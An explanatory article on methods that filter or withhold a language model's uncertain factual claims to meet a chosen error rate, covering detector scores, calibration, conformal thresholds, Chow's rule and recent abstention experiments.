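# Letting language models withhold or hedge uncertain claims at a guaranteed error rate

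## Claims, detector scores and labelled answers

When a language model gives a long answer, some of its statements may be false. A family of methods from statistics and machine learning checks the statements after the model has written its answer. A detector gives each statement a score, higher when the statement seems more likely to be true, and a rule then determines whether the user sees the statement as written, a weaker version of it, or nothing. Sometimes the rule leaves the whole question unanswered. Plenty of fact-checking software does something similar, but these methods also guarantee a limit on the errors that get through. The user chooses a target error rate, written α (10%, say), and the method sets its rule so that errors provably stay within α, provided certain assumptions hold.

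Leading models still get many facts wrong when they answer from memory, and they differ greatly in how readily they decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests both. This benchmark of factual recall originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. For *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, the company dropped the questions that had become too easy. On that version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, which is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with no penalty for declining. It must therefore get about 22% of the questions wrong and decline or only partly answer the remaining 10% or so.

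The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct (wrong, partial or declined), so it measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and this does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the rate is 11%, with a net score of 54. Solving for the shares gives Gemini roughly 59% right, a little under 5% wrong and 37% declined or partial. That is about thirteen right answers for each wrong one, against three for Fable 5.1, although Fable gets more questions right. (These are hard questions, and nobody should take the figures as error rates for everyday use.)

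The balance can also change between versions of one model. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A user who wants a particular error rate can't rely on the model's own tendency to abstain. The alternative is a rule outside the model, which needs claims to act on, a score for each claim, and past answers already checked for accuracy.

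### Splitting an answer into claims

A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can judge true or false by itself. In a mathematical argument, each step can be a claim, though its truth often depends on the steps before it. Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist: "Ruth Aldane was a botanist, born in Leeds in 1871, who taught at the University of Edinburgh and won the Linnean Medal." The sentence contains five claims. A detector scores them, and a person labels them using a good biography, as follows.

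| Claim | Detector score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Aldane was a botanist | 0.97 | true |
| Aldane was born in Leeds | 0.92 | true |
| Aldane was born in 1871 | 0.81 | false |
| Aldane taught at the University of Edinburgh | 0.60 | true |
| Aldane won the Linnean Medal | 0.40 | false |

The third claim is only slightly wrong, since Aldane was born in 1874, but the medal is made up.

A language model now usually does the splitting. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, prompted GPT-4 to break each answer into claims and, after filtering, to merge the remaining claims into readable text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, for both steps. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the table repeats the name "Aldane" five times.

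How finely to split an answer is a choice that affects the results. If the splitter had kept "born in Leeds in 1871" as a single claim, that claim would be false, and removing it would lose the correct birthplace along with the wrong year. The share of false claims would also rise from two in five to two in four, even though the answer is unchanged. Mohri and Hashimoto also point out that there is no agreed way to split a text, so calling one 80% correct means little unless you say how you split it.

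The mathematics assumes that the merged text is true exactly when every claim in it is true. But if the merging model joins two true claims with "as a result", it adds a causal claim that may be false and that no detector scored. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the merged text so that users can check it.

In the formal treatment, a claim is true if it follows from some reference, which might be one Wikipedia page or everything a search engine can find. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims by hand, using Google, as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. They counted the first two as true and the last two as false, so a correct claim that nobody could confirm counted as an error. They did the labelling themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. Chen and colleagues had gpt-5-nano label the claims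 and compared its labels with human ones. Whatever the procedure, the guarantee covers only what the labeller counts as an error, so if the labeller tends to accept plausible falsehoods, the guaranteed error rate will not include them.

### Where the scores come from

One way to score a claim is to ask the model the same question several more times, with enough randomness in its choice of words that the answers differ, and count how many of the new answers contain the claim. Mohri and Hashimoto sampled five extra answers and had GPT-4 do the counting. The idea is that a fact the model learned from many texts tends to appear in every answer, while a model that invents a medal will probably name a different one in the next answer. Five samples allow only six possible scores, so ties are common, and Mohri and Hashimoto broke them with a second score. The method can miss a mistake that the model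 makes consistently. If most of what people have written about Aldane wrongly gives 1871 as her birth year, all five answers may well repeat it.

Another source is the model's stated confidence, obtained by showing a model the claim and asking how likely it is to be true. Chen and colleagues tried prompts with and without reference text, and with and without the relevant evidence highlighted. They also varied whether the model reasoned before answering, whether it gave a number between 0 and 1 or a yes or no, and whether they used one reply or the average of five. Stated confidence can mislead even in recent models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

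A detector can compare a claim with a trusted reference text, if one exists. Natural language inference models, which are typically small, take two passages and estimate whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Chen and colleagues tried this on whole documents and sentence by sentence. In their strict sentence-level version, a claim counts as supported only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it. A milder version averages the scores of all sentences that support or contradict the claim. Checking sentence by sentence can miss support that is spread across several sentences. If one sentence of Aldane's biography gives her mother's address in Leeds and another says she was born at that address, neither sentence alone establishes the birthplace. In their tests, the small inference models did at least as well as language models asked for a confidence,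 with less than a hundredth of the computation. But Chen and colleagues also made the generous assumption that the system always retrieves a reference sufficient to answer the question. When the reference doesn't address the claim, this kind of detector has little evidence to use.

The remaining kind of detector, called a probe, uses the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes a claim. A probe is a small classifier trained on claims labelled true or false, and is often just a weighted sum of the activations, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Running a probe takes very little extra computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which people who use the model only through a company's interface don't have. A probe trained on biographies may also have learned patterns specific to biographies.

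### Ranking claims and matching frequencies

A score can be good in two different ways, and it can have either one without the other.

The first is ranking, which means true claims should score above false ones. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true claim outscores a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. The Aldane biography has three true claims and two false ones, which make six pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim scores higher in five of them. The exception pairs the false birth year, at 0.81, with the true Edinburgh claim, at 0.60. The AUROC within this answer is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

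The second is calibration, which means that scores match real frequencies. About 80% of claims that score 0.8 should be true, and likewise for every other score. In symbols, P(true | score = s) = s. A single answer is too little data to test this. The five scores for Aldane add up to 3.7, so if the detector is calibrated, many such answers would contain 3.7 true claims on average. Finding three in one answer is not evidence for or against calibration.

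Cubing a score that is calibrated and ranks claims well preserves the ranking but not the calibration. Aldane's scores become 0.91, 0.78, 0.53, 0.22 and 0.06. Their order is unchanged, and so is the AUROC, but claims that are true 60% of the time now score 0.22. A score can also be calibrated without ranking claims. If 60% of a model's claims on some set of questions are true and the detector scores every claim 0.60, the score matches the frequency perfectly but is useless for deciding which claims to remove.

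If one sets a threshold (the score below which the system withholds a claim) from labelled data, only the order of the scores matters. Cubing every score, for example, also cubes the threshold, so the same claims survive. The proofs hold even if the order is poor. Mohri and Hashimoto tested one detector that assigned random numbers and another that simply favoured claims near the start of the answer, and their guarantee covers both. A bad ranking does make the text worse, because the filter has to remove true claims to remove the false ones. In Aldane's biography, any threshold high enough to remove the wrong birth year also removes Edinburgh.

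Scores need to match observed frequencies when somebody reads them as probabilities, as when the system prints "81% likely" beside a claim or a rule weighs the chance of error against the drawbacks of saying nothing. In these cases a badly calibrated score does direct harm. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking, because with enough labelled claims one can learn that a score of 0.22 really means 60% and relabel the scale. Relabelling that preserves order cannot fix a ranking, so the birth year stays above Edinburgh, and getting it below takes a better detector.

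### The calibration set and exchangeability

The labelled data used to set a threshold are called the calibration set, though the set has no necessary connection with calibration in the sense just described. It consists of past questions, each with the model's answer, the detector scores of the claims and their truth labels. It is used only to set the threshold, so the detector should not have been trained on it. A probe does better on claims it was trained on, so its scores on those questions would look more trustworthy than its scores on new ones.

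Calibration sets can be small. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled answers to 50 questions from each of three public collections, then split each batch in half at random, 1,000 times over, setting a threshold on one half and counting errors on the other. These three collections, and a medical one, recur throughout the research:

- FActScore: requests for short biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, with the page as the reference for checking each claim.
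- Natural Questions: real queries that people typed into Google's search engine, with annotated answers.
- MATH: competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, where the claims are steps of a solution.
- MedLFQA: medical questions that call for an answer of a paragraph or so, with long reference answers.

The tasks differ in difficulty. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, most of the biographies GPT-4 wrote contained at least one false claim, while about three-quarters of its answers on Natural Questions and MATH contained none.

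The proofs need an assumption that connects past questions to a new one, and the usual one is exchangeability. The n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable if every ordering of the n + 1 examples is equally probable, so the new example is equally likely to be in any position. This is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one source. For example, if a fixed set of 100 questions is shuffled and drawn one at a time, the draws are exchangeable but not independent, because a question that has come up can't come up again.

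We can assign each answer a single number, such as the score of its highest-scoring false claim, which is 0.81 for the Aldane biography. Nine calibration answers and one new answer give ten numbers. If no two are equal, the assumption makes the new answer's number equally likely to have any rank from largest to smallest, so the chance that it exceeds the other nine is exactly 1 in 10. This is true regardless of how the detector works or how accurate it is. Conformal prediction, the technique of setting a threshold by ranking calibration examples, relies on this fact.

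Each example in the line is a whole question with its answer. Fifty biographies of twenty claims each yield a thousand labels but count as only fifty examples in the proof, because claims about the same person come from the same answer and tend to be right or wrong together. Exchangeability is much easier to arrange in an experiment than in use. When researchers split one set of questions at random, the two halves are exchangeable by construction. A company that labels its users' questions in January and applies the threshold in June must assume that June's questions, and the model answering them, still resemble January's.

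## When withholding a claim is the better decision

Withholding a claim can deprive the reader of true information they wanted, but showing a false claim usually does more harm. Anyone who can put numbers on both harms can calculate when to withhold a claim. C. K. Chow did this in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could leave doubtful ones to a human, and he returned to the problem in 1970.

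### Chow's rule and confidence targets

Suppose that a wrong answer costs E, declining costs R, and a right answer costs nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p)E on average, while declining costs R for certain. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p)E < R, which rearranges to

p > 1 − R/E.

Under Chow's rule, if an error is ten times as bad as declining, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. At exactly 90%, answering and declining are equally good. If declining is as bad as an error, or worse, the system should never decline. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) applies the same reasoning when some errors are worse than others, by comparing R, the loss from declining, with the expected loss of the best available answer.

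Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restated the rule as a marking scheme for language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the instructions state openly. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 therefore means a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 means 0.75 (the paper prints 2 here, but the formula gives 3), and a penalty of 9 means 0.9. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking is the case t = 0, where any guess with some chance of success beats silence. Kalai and colleagues went through ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit at all for "I don't know". They argue that models keep bluffing because such tests reward it.

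Stating the threshold in the prompt allows one model to be best at every setting. If the prompt doesn't mention a penalty for errors, a cautious model will do best under a high penalty and a bold model under a low one, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm depends on the application and the user, so Kalai and colleagues accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds for benchmarks. Someone who sets up a filter for one purpose can choose a less arbitrary threshold.

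Later papers use the same rule with payoffs on a different scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests a version that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for silence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for silence. Multiplying the original payoffs by 1 − t gives Terven's, and adding t to those gives Moon's. The best decision is the same in all three versions, but at t = 0.9 a difference between two systems' scores is ten times smaller on the later scales than on the original one.

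### Deciding claim by claim

In the example of the five claims about the invented botanist Ruth Aldane, each true claim shown earns 1 point and each false one loses 9. We also assume that the detector is calibrated, so its scores are probabilities.

| Claim | Probability of being true | Expected points if shown |
|---|---|---|
| Aldane was a botanist | 0.97 | +0.7 |
| Aldane was born in Leeds | 0.92 | +0.2 |
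| Aldane was born in 1871 | 0.81 | −0.9 |
| Aldane taught at the University of Edinburgh | 0.60 | −3.0 |
| Aldane won the Linnean Medal | 0.40 | −5.0 |

The system should show the first two claims and remove the rest. The expected score is then 0.9 points, compared with −8.0 for showing everything. The Edinburgh claim is true, so removing it forfeits a point, but at 60% showing it would have lowered the expected score.

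This calculation may seem to leave something out. Errors in one answer tend to come together: if the model has confused Aldane with another botanist, the birth year and the medal may be wrong for the same reason. But as long as the points simply add up over claims, this makes no difference to the decision. Let aᵢ be 1 if the system shows claim i and 0 if it removes it, and let pᵢ be the probability that the claim is true. The expected total is

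Σ aᵢ [pᵢ − 9(1 − pᵢ)],

because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent. Each bracket contains only its own claim's probability. The best total therefore comes from showing every claim whose bracket is positive, which is Chow's rule applied to each claim separately.

For example, suppose an answer has two claims, each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, both are true 90.25% of the time, exactly one is false 9.5% of the time, and both are false 0.25% of the time, so the average score is 0.9025 × 2 − 0.095 × 8 − 0.0025 × 18 = 1. If the claims are always both true or both false, the average is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 18, which is also 1, but the system loses 18 points in one answer out of 20 instead of one in 400. Someone who throws away an answer on finding a single mistake would still prefer linked errors, because they spoil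 fewer answers. That person needs a loss that doesn't add up over claims, which a later section covers.

The probabilities should already reflect everything the system knows. If a search shows that the medal was made up, the birth year may also be less likely to be correct, and the rule should use the lower probability.

Nor do all claims need the same payoffs. If a claim is worth v when true and does harm h when false, the system should show it when p > h/(v + h). A drug dose and the year of the drug's discovery can have very different thresholds in the same answer. (The choice here is only between showing a claim and removing it. Weakening the claim is a third possibility, which also has its own section.)

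With the payoffs fixed, a detector's score only has to put each claim on the correct side of the threshold. At t = 0.9, giving 0.99 to a claim whose real probability is 0.91 does no harm, but giving 0.91 to a claim whose real probability is 0.85 means showing a claim that should be withheld. Mistakes near the threshold also lose few points. By the formula (p − t)/(1 − t), wrongly showing a claim with a probability of 0.88 loses 0.2 points on average, while wrongly showing the medal claim loses 5. A detector that serves users with many different thresholds has to be accurate across its whole scale, because a threshold may fall anywhere on it.

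### Fixing an error rate instead of a price

Often nobody can put a number on how bad a wrong answer or a withheld answer is. Franc and colleagues note that the two may not even be measured in the same units (one might be harm to patients and the other hours of a doctor's time). A user may find it easier to set a limit, α, on selective error, the error rate among answered questions, such as 10%. The task is then to answer as many questions as possible while keeping selective error at or below α. A user can instead set a minimum answer rate. If staff can handle only 30% of the questions, the system must answer at least 70%, and the task is to make selective error as low as possible.

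Franc and colleagues proved that the best system for either task has the same form as Chow's. It answers when the risk of error is below a cut-off and declines when the risk is above it. At the cut-off, it may have to answer a random fraction of the questions. Whatever share of questions a system answers, it makes the fewest errors by choosing those with the lowest risk. If it declined questions with a 10% risk while answering equally common ones with a 30% risk, swapping the two would reduce errors without changing the answer rate.

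However, the cut-off is not α. For example, a model might be right 97%, 92%, 81%, 60% and 40% of the time on five equally common kinds of question.

| Questions the system answers | Answer rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| The 97% kind | 20% | 3% |
| The 97% and 92% kinds | 40% | 5.5% |
| All but the 60% and 40% kinds | 60% | 10% |
| All but the 40% kind | 80% | 17.5% |
| All | 100% | 26% |

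A limit of 10% lets the system answer questions on which it has a 19% chance of being wrong, because the safer questions bring the average down. Under a penalty of 9, it would decline them. People who ask for "at most 10% errors" may well assume, wrongly, that each answer they see is at least 90% likely to be right. Stopping at this point in the table suits someone who considers an error between 1.5 and about 4.3 times as bad as a correct answer is good. With a limit of 12%, the system could also answer about 21% of the questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, picked at random.

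The cut-off also depends on what else people ask. If we add a sixth, equally common kind of question that the model always gets right, the 10% limit now lets the system answer a third of the questions it gets right 60% of the time, although those questions haven't changed. That couldn't happen if the cut-off were based on fixed penalties for wrong and withheld answers. This dependence is a drawback of stating the goal as an error rate, as most guarantees in the rest of the field do.

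The risk–coverage curve plots selective error against the answer rate, which researchers usually call "coverage". It shows the whole trade-off before anyone has chosen a cost or a limit. In the example, a score that ranked questions at random would give a flat line at 26%. The curve, like a threshold set from labelled data, depends only on the order of the scores, and Franc and colleagues require only that this order be right. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective error across all answer rates from 0 to 1. This average can mislead someone who needs an error rate of 3%, because they care only about the left end of the curve, where two detectors with the same area can differ a lot.

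### Perfect selection and unfamiliar questions

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied whether a system could avoid all mistakes by declining to answer in some cases. They assumed that the labels contain no noise and that the correct rule belongs to a known family of candidates. Suppose that seeds die above some exact temperature, and that in past trials they always survived up to 40 °C and always died from 46 °C up. Any cut-off between the two fits the data. A system that predicts survival up to 40 °C and death from 46 °C, and declines in between, can't be wrong.

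The general method is to answer only where all candidate rules that fit the data agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that no other method with guaranteed zero error answers more questions. In the seed example the gap shrinks as trials accumulate, and they proved that for any finite family of rules the answer rate approaches 100% as data accumulate. But they constructed infinite families and kinds of data for which guaranteeing zero error requires declining every question. The method's assumptions fail for language models, because nobody can write down a family of rules that is certain to include one that answers every factual question correctly. Practical methods therefore aim for a small error rate rather than zero.

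Uncertainty can come from an ambiguous input or an unfamiliar one, and Chow's rule deals well only with the first. If a handwritten stroke lies halfway between a 1 and a 7, a probability near one half describes the situation correctly, and the system declines to answer. But a system trained only on digits has to divide its probability among the ten digits even when the input is a Greek letter, and it may well give 99% to one of them. That probability is meaningless, so comparing it with a threshold doesn't help. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs requires a separate measure of how far the input lies from the training examples. More training examples can make Greek letters familiar, but they won't resolve the ambiguity of the stroke.

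Language models can fail in a related way on obscure subjects. Moon tested models on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, taking equal numbers of PopQA questions at every level of popularity, including very obscure subjects. Moon asked the models whether their own answers were right and used labelled TriviaQA answers to convert the replies into probabilities. With a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if it had declined all of them. When Moon used PopQA answers for the conversion and tested on TriviaQA, the system was too cautious, but this did much less damage.

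### The share a system has to decline

A limit on selective error also implies a minimum amount of declining, which one can compute without knowing anything about the detector. Let μ be the error rate if the system answered everything, and let q be the answer rate. The answered questions contribute errors amounting to at most αq of all questions. The declined questions would contribute at most 1 − q, which happens if the model would have got every one of them wrong. So μ ≤ αq + (1 − q), and therefore

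1 − q ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

A model whose error rate is above the target must decline some questions to meet it. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calls the minimum share it must decline an abstention floor. If the model gets 24% of all questions wrong (μ = 0.24) and at most 10% of the answers shown may be wrong (α = 0.10), the floor is 15.6%. Out of 100 questions, the model gets 76 right, and for these to make up 90% of the answers shown, it can show at most 76/0.9 = 84.4 answers. The 0.24 error rate is from a model with 72 billion parameters that had to find names in news text. A model with 3 billion parameters had an error rate of 0.42 on the same task, which raises the floor to 35.6%. On a version of Natural Questions, five models had an average error rate of 0.80, so a 10% target would mean declining at least 78% of questions.

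The same calculation applies to current models such as Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. If at most 10% of the answers it showed were allowed to be wrong, it could show at most 75.6 answers per 100 questions and would have to leave more than 24% unanswered.

A system reaches the floor only if it never declines a question it would have answered correctly. In the example with five kinds of question, μ is 26% and the floor is 17.8%, but the best rule declines 40%. Half of the questions it declines would have had correct answers, and the system has no way to tell which half. A better detector can close this gap. To lower the floor itself, one needs a more accurate model or a looser target. (Kotte also gives a version for graded losses, in which the largest possible loss M replaces the 1 in the denominator.)

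### Models that know the payoffs

In the methods described so far, something outside the model compares a probability with a threshold. It would be simpler to tell the model the payoffs and let it decide whether to withhold a claim. Several groups tested this in 2026.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0, and varied the penalty for errors up to 100. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, the abstention rate hardly changed as the penalty rose. The researchers also asked the models for their confidence and counted an answer as an abstention whenever that confidence fell below the correct threshold. With penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of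 all ten models they report. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 nano went from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it. That seems right, but all ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by declining everything. The confidence figures were also far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence averaged 89% and differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

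*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found models more responsive. The team, at Google DeepMind, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, plus a fifth option for asking for help. They told the models to choose the fifth option if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, mostly on questions where its confidence, measured beforehand, was low. But it was too cautious, unlike the models on Humanity's Last Exam. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma 3 27B's behavior depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the original prompt it almost never abstained at most thresholds, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best at the 100% threshold.

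Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's activations directly. Shifting them towards the pattern typical of high confidence cut abstention to 7%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 66.5%, so something like confidence does affect the choice, though its effect may be too weak. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied unanswerable questions and found components in the later layers that promote abstaining but often don't outweigh the earlier layers' push towards answering.

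Whether payoffs encourage abstention by rewarding it or by penalizing wrong answers seems to matter more than their size. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered PopQA questions under announced payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. These payoffs imply that the model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 0.7, but 41.8% of its answers were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 moves that threshold to about 0.994, yet 42.5% of the answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered the share to 28.5%, although the model should then have abstained on every question because an answer could earn at most 1 point.

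Moon's experiment separates the effect of the threshold from that of the prompt's wording. The main part used 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and 500 questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold. The 91% rate, viewed alone, could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the models were following the rule.

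Moon tested whether the models failed to follow the threshold because they lacked an estimate of how likely they were to be right. The test supplied the probability that a candidate answer was correct, and the models had to decide whether to give that answer. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

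Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, four frontier models tested in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below a model that always abstains. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, which may follow such instructions better.

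Training can also build the payoffs into a model. *TIAR* (2026) points out that one existing scheme, which scores a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, fixes the threshold at 0.5 whatever the user's stakes. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers trained a small model on school mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. At first, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. With a penalty of about 3, answering is worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. Training soon lifted the model above that level, so it kept answering 94% of the problems. With a penalty of about 9, the required accuracy is 90%. The model reached only 77% in one run and 80% in another, and it stopped answering altogether. This matches Chow's rule applied to average accuracy, but applying the rule to each problem would presumably have let the model keep answering the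 easy ones.

Terven and colleagues compared telling, training and filtering in one model, Qwen3-14B, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Rewarding the model for good decisions during training gave mixed results, and the three changes they made to the procedure brought no consistent gain. Part of the difficulty lies in the method, which compares several sampled responses to the same question. If all of them are answers, a higher penalty threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and the comparison teaches the model nothing about when to abstain. A threshold outside the model did better, especially with a detector trained on 8,000 labelled answers:

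| System | TriviaQA: answer rate | TriviaQA: selective error | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Outside threshold on the model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Outside threshold on the trained detector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always declining | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |

The detector and the method for converting its scores into probabilities were both built using TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, a short-answer version of Natural Questions, even the best system did no better than withholding every answer. Errors in automatic marking explain some of the shortfall. The marking had rejected 40 of 150 sampled responses that a reviewer accepted as correct, but the detector's score was still −0.004 after these labels were fixed.

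## What counts as an error and what is promised about it

A 10% limit on errors must specify what the 10% is a percentage of. The previous section took it as a percentage of the questions answered, but it could also be a percentage of all questions, of all long answers, or of the claims within an answer. A system can meet one of these limits and miss another by a wide margin.

Two common targets apply to long answers from which a system removes individual claims. For one question, let R be the number of claims shown and V the number of those that are false. Two other targets apply to systems that either answer a question or decline to. Let A = 1 if the system answers, and W = 1 if its answer is wrong, or would have been wrong had it not declined.

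| Target | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Any-error rate | P(V ≥ 1) | How often the text shown contains at least one false claim |
| Expected false-claim share | E[V / max(R, 1)] | The fraction of claims shown that are false, averaged over answers |
| Selective error | P(W = 1 given A = 1) | The error rate among the questions answered |
| Joint error | P(A = 1 and W = 1) | The share of all questions that the system answers wrongly |

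Writing max(R, 1) instead of R only avoids dividing by zero when the system shows nothing.

### Any false claim, or a share of them

Suppose again that the scores of the five claims about Ruth Aldane are true probabilities, and that the system shows claims from the highest score down.

| Last claim shown | Expected false-claim share | Any-error rate if errors are independent | Any-error rate, lowest to highest possible |
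|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist (0.97) | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Born in Leeds (0.92) | 5.5% | 10.8% | 8–11% |
| Born in 1871 (0.81) | 10% | 27.7% | 19–30% |
| Taught at Edinburgh (0.60) | 17.5% | 56.6% | 40–70% |
| Linnean Medal (0.40) | 26% | 82.7% | 60–100% |

The first three claims have error probabilities of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.19, so the expected number of false claims among them is 0.30. The expected share of false claims is 0.30/3, or 10%, so a 10% limit on that share allows all three. This is true however the errors depend on each other.

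The any-error rate, the probability that at least one claim is false, does depend on how often errors occur together. For the first two claims, it is 11% minus the probability that both are false. If the errors are independent, that probability is only 0.24%, so the any-error rate is 10.8% and a 10% limit allows just one claim. If both are false at least 1% of the time, the limit allows two. It never allows the first three, because the birth year alone is wrong 19% of the time.

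The gap widens as answers get longer. An answer with 20 independent claims, each 99.5% likely to be true, has an expected false-claim share of 0.5% but an any-error rate of 9.5%. Real answers can also differ greatly on one measure and hardly at all on the other. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B answer 60 TriviaQA questions with the help of Wikipedia searches. Before any filtering, 12.4% of Luna's claims and 13.6% of Llama's lacked support. But 14.7% of Luna's answers contained an unsupported claim, against 33.2% of Llama's. (Each model judged its own claims, so the comparison is rough.)

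Statisticians face a similar choice when they test many hypotheses at once. They can limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of rejecting even one true hypothesis. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of rejections that are mistaken. If we test the hypothesis "this claim is false" for each claim, and show the claim only when we reject that hypothesis, the any-error rate is the family-wise error rate and the expected false-claim share is the false discovery rate. In the usual testing problem the hypotheses are fixed and the average is only over the data, whereas here it is also over questions.

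Benjamini and Hochberg noted that the two rates are equal when all the hypotheses are true and that otherwise the false discovery rate is smaller. Here, the rates are equal when every claim the model makes is false, because all the claims shown are then false. The false share of an answer is at most 1, and it is zero if no false claim appears, so limiting the chance of any false claim to 10% also keeps the expected false share within 10%. Limiting the expected share to 10%, however, does not guarantee that the chance of any false claim stays within 10%, as the third row of the table shows.

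Mohri and Hashimoto describe a target between limiting the chance of any false claim and limiting the expected share of false claims. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − α, at least a fraction *a* of the claims shown are true. With *a* = 0.9 and α = 0.10, on average nine answers in ten must be at least 90% true, while the tenth may be entirely false. The expected share of false claims could then reach 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%. In their experiments, replacing the limit on any false claim with this looser target gained little.

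### Errors among answers, or among all questions

Joint error equals selective error multiplied by the answer rate. If a system answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 of those 20 wrong, its joint error is 10%, but its selective error is 50%.

A system can meet a limit on joint error without a useful detector. Suppose a model would be wrong on half of all questions, and the system answers a random fifth of them. Because it withholds the rest, only 10% of all questions get a wrong answer, which meets a 10% limit on joint error. Its selective error is still 50%, since half of the answers it gives are wrong.

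Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit joint error, which they call "hallucination risk". Because a system that always abstains has zero risk, they look for the threshold that meets the limit with the fewest abstentions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, limit selective error and call it a false discovery rate. The name makes sense if each question in a large batch is treated as a hypothesis and each answer given as a discovery. Readers who compare "hallucination rates" or "false discovery rates" across papers need to check whether each rate is a share of all questions or only of those answered.

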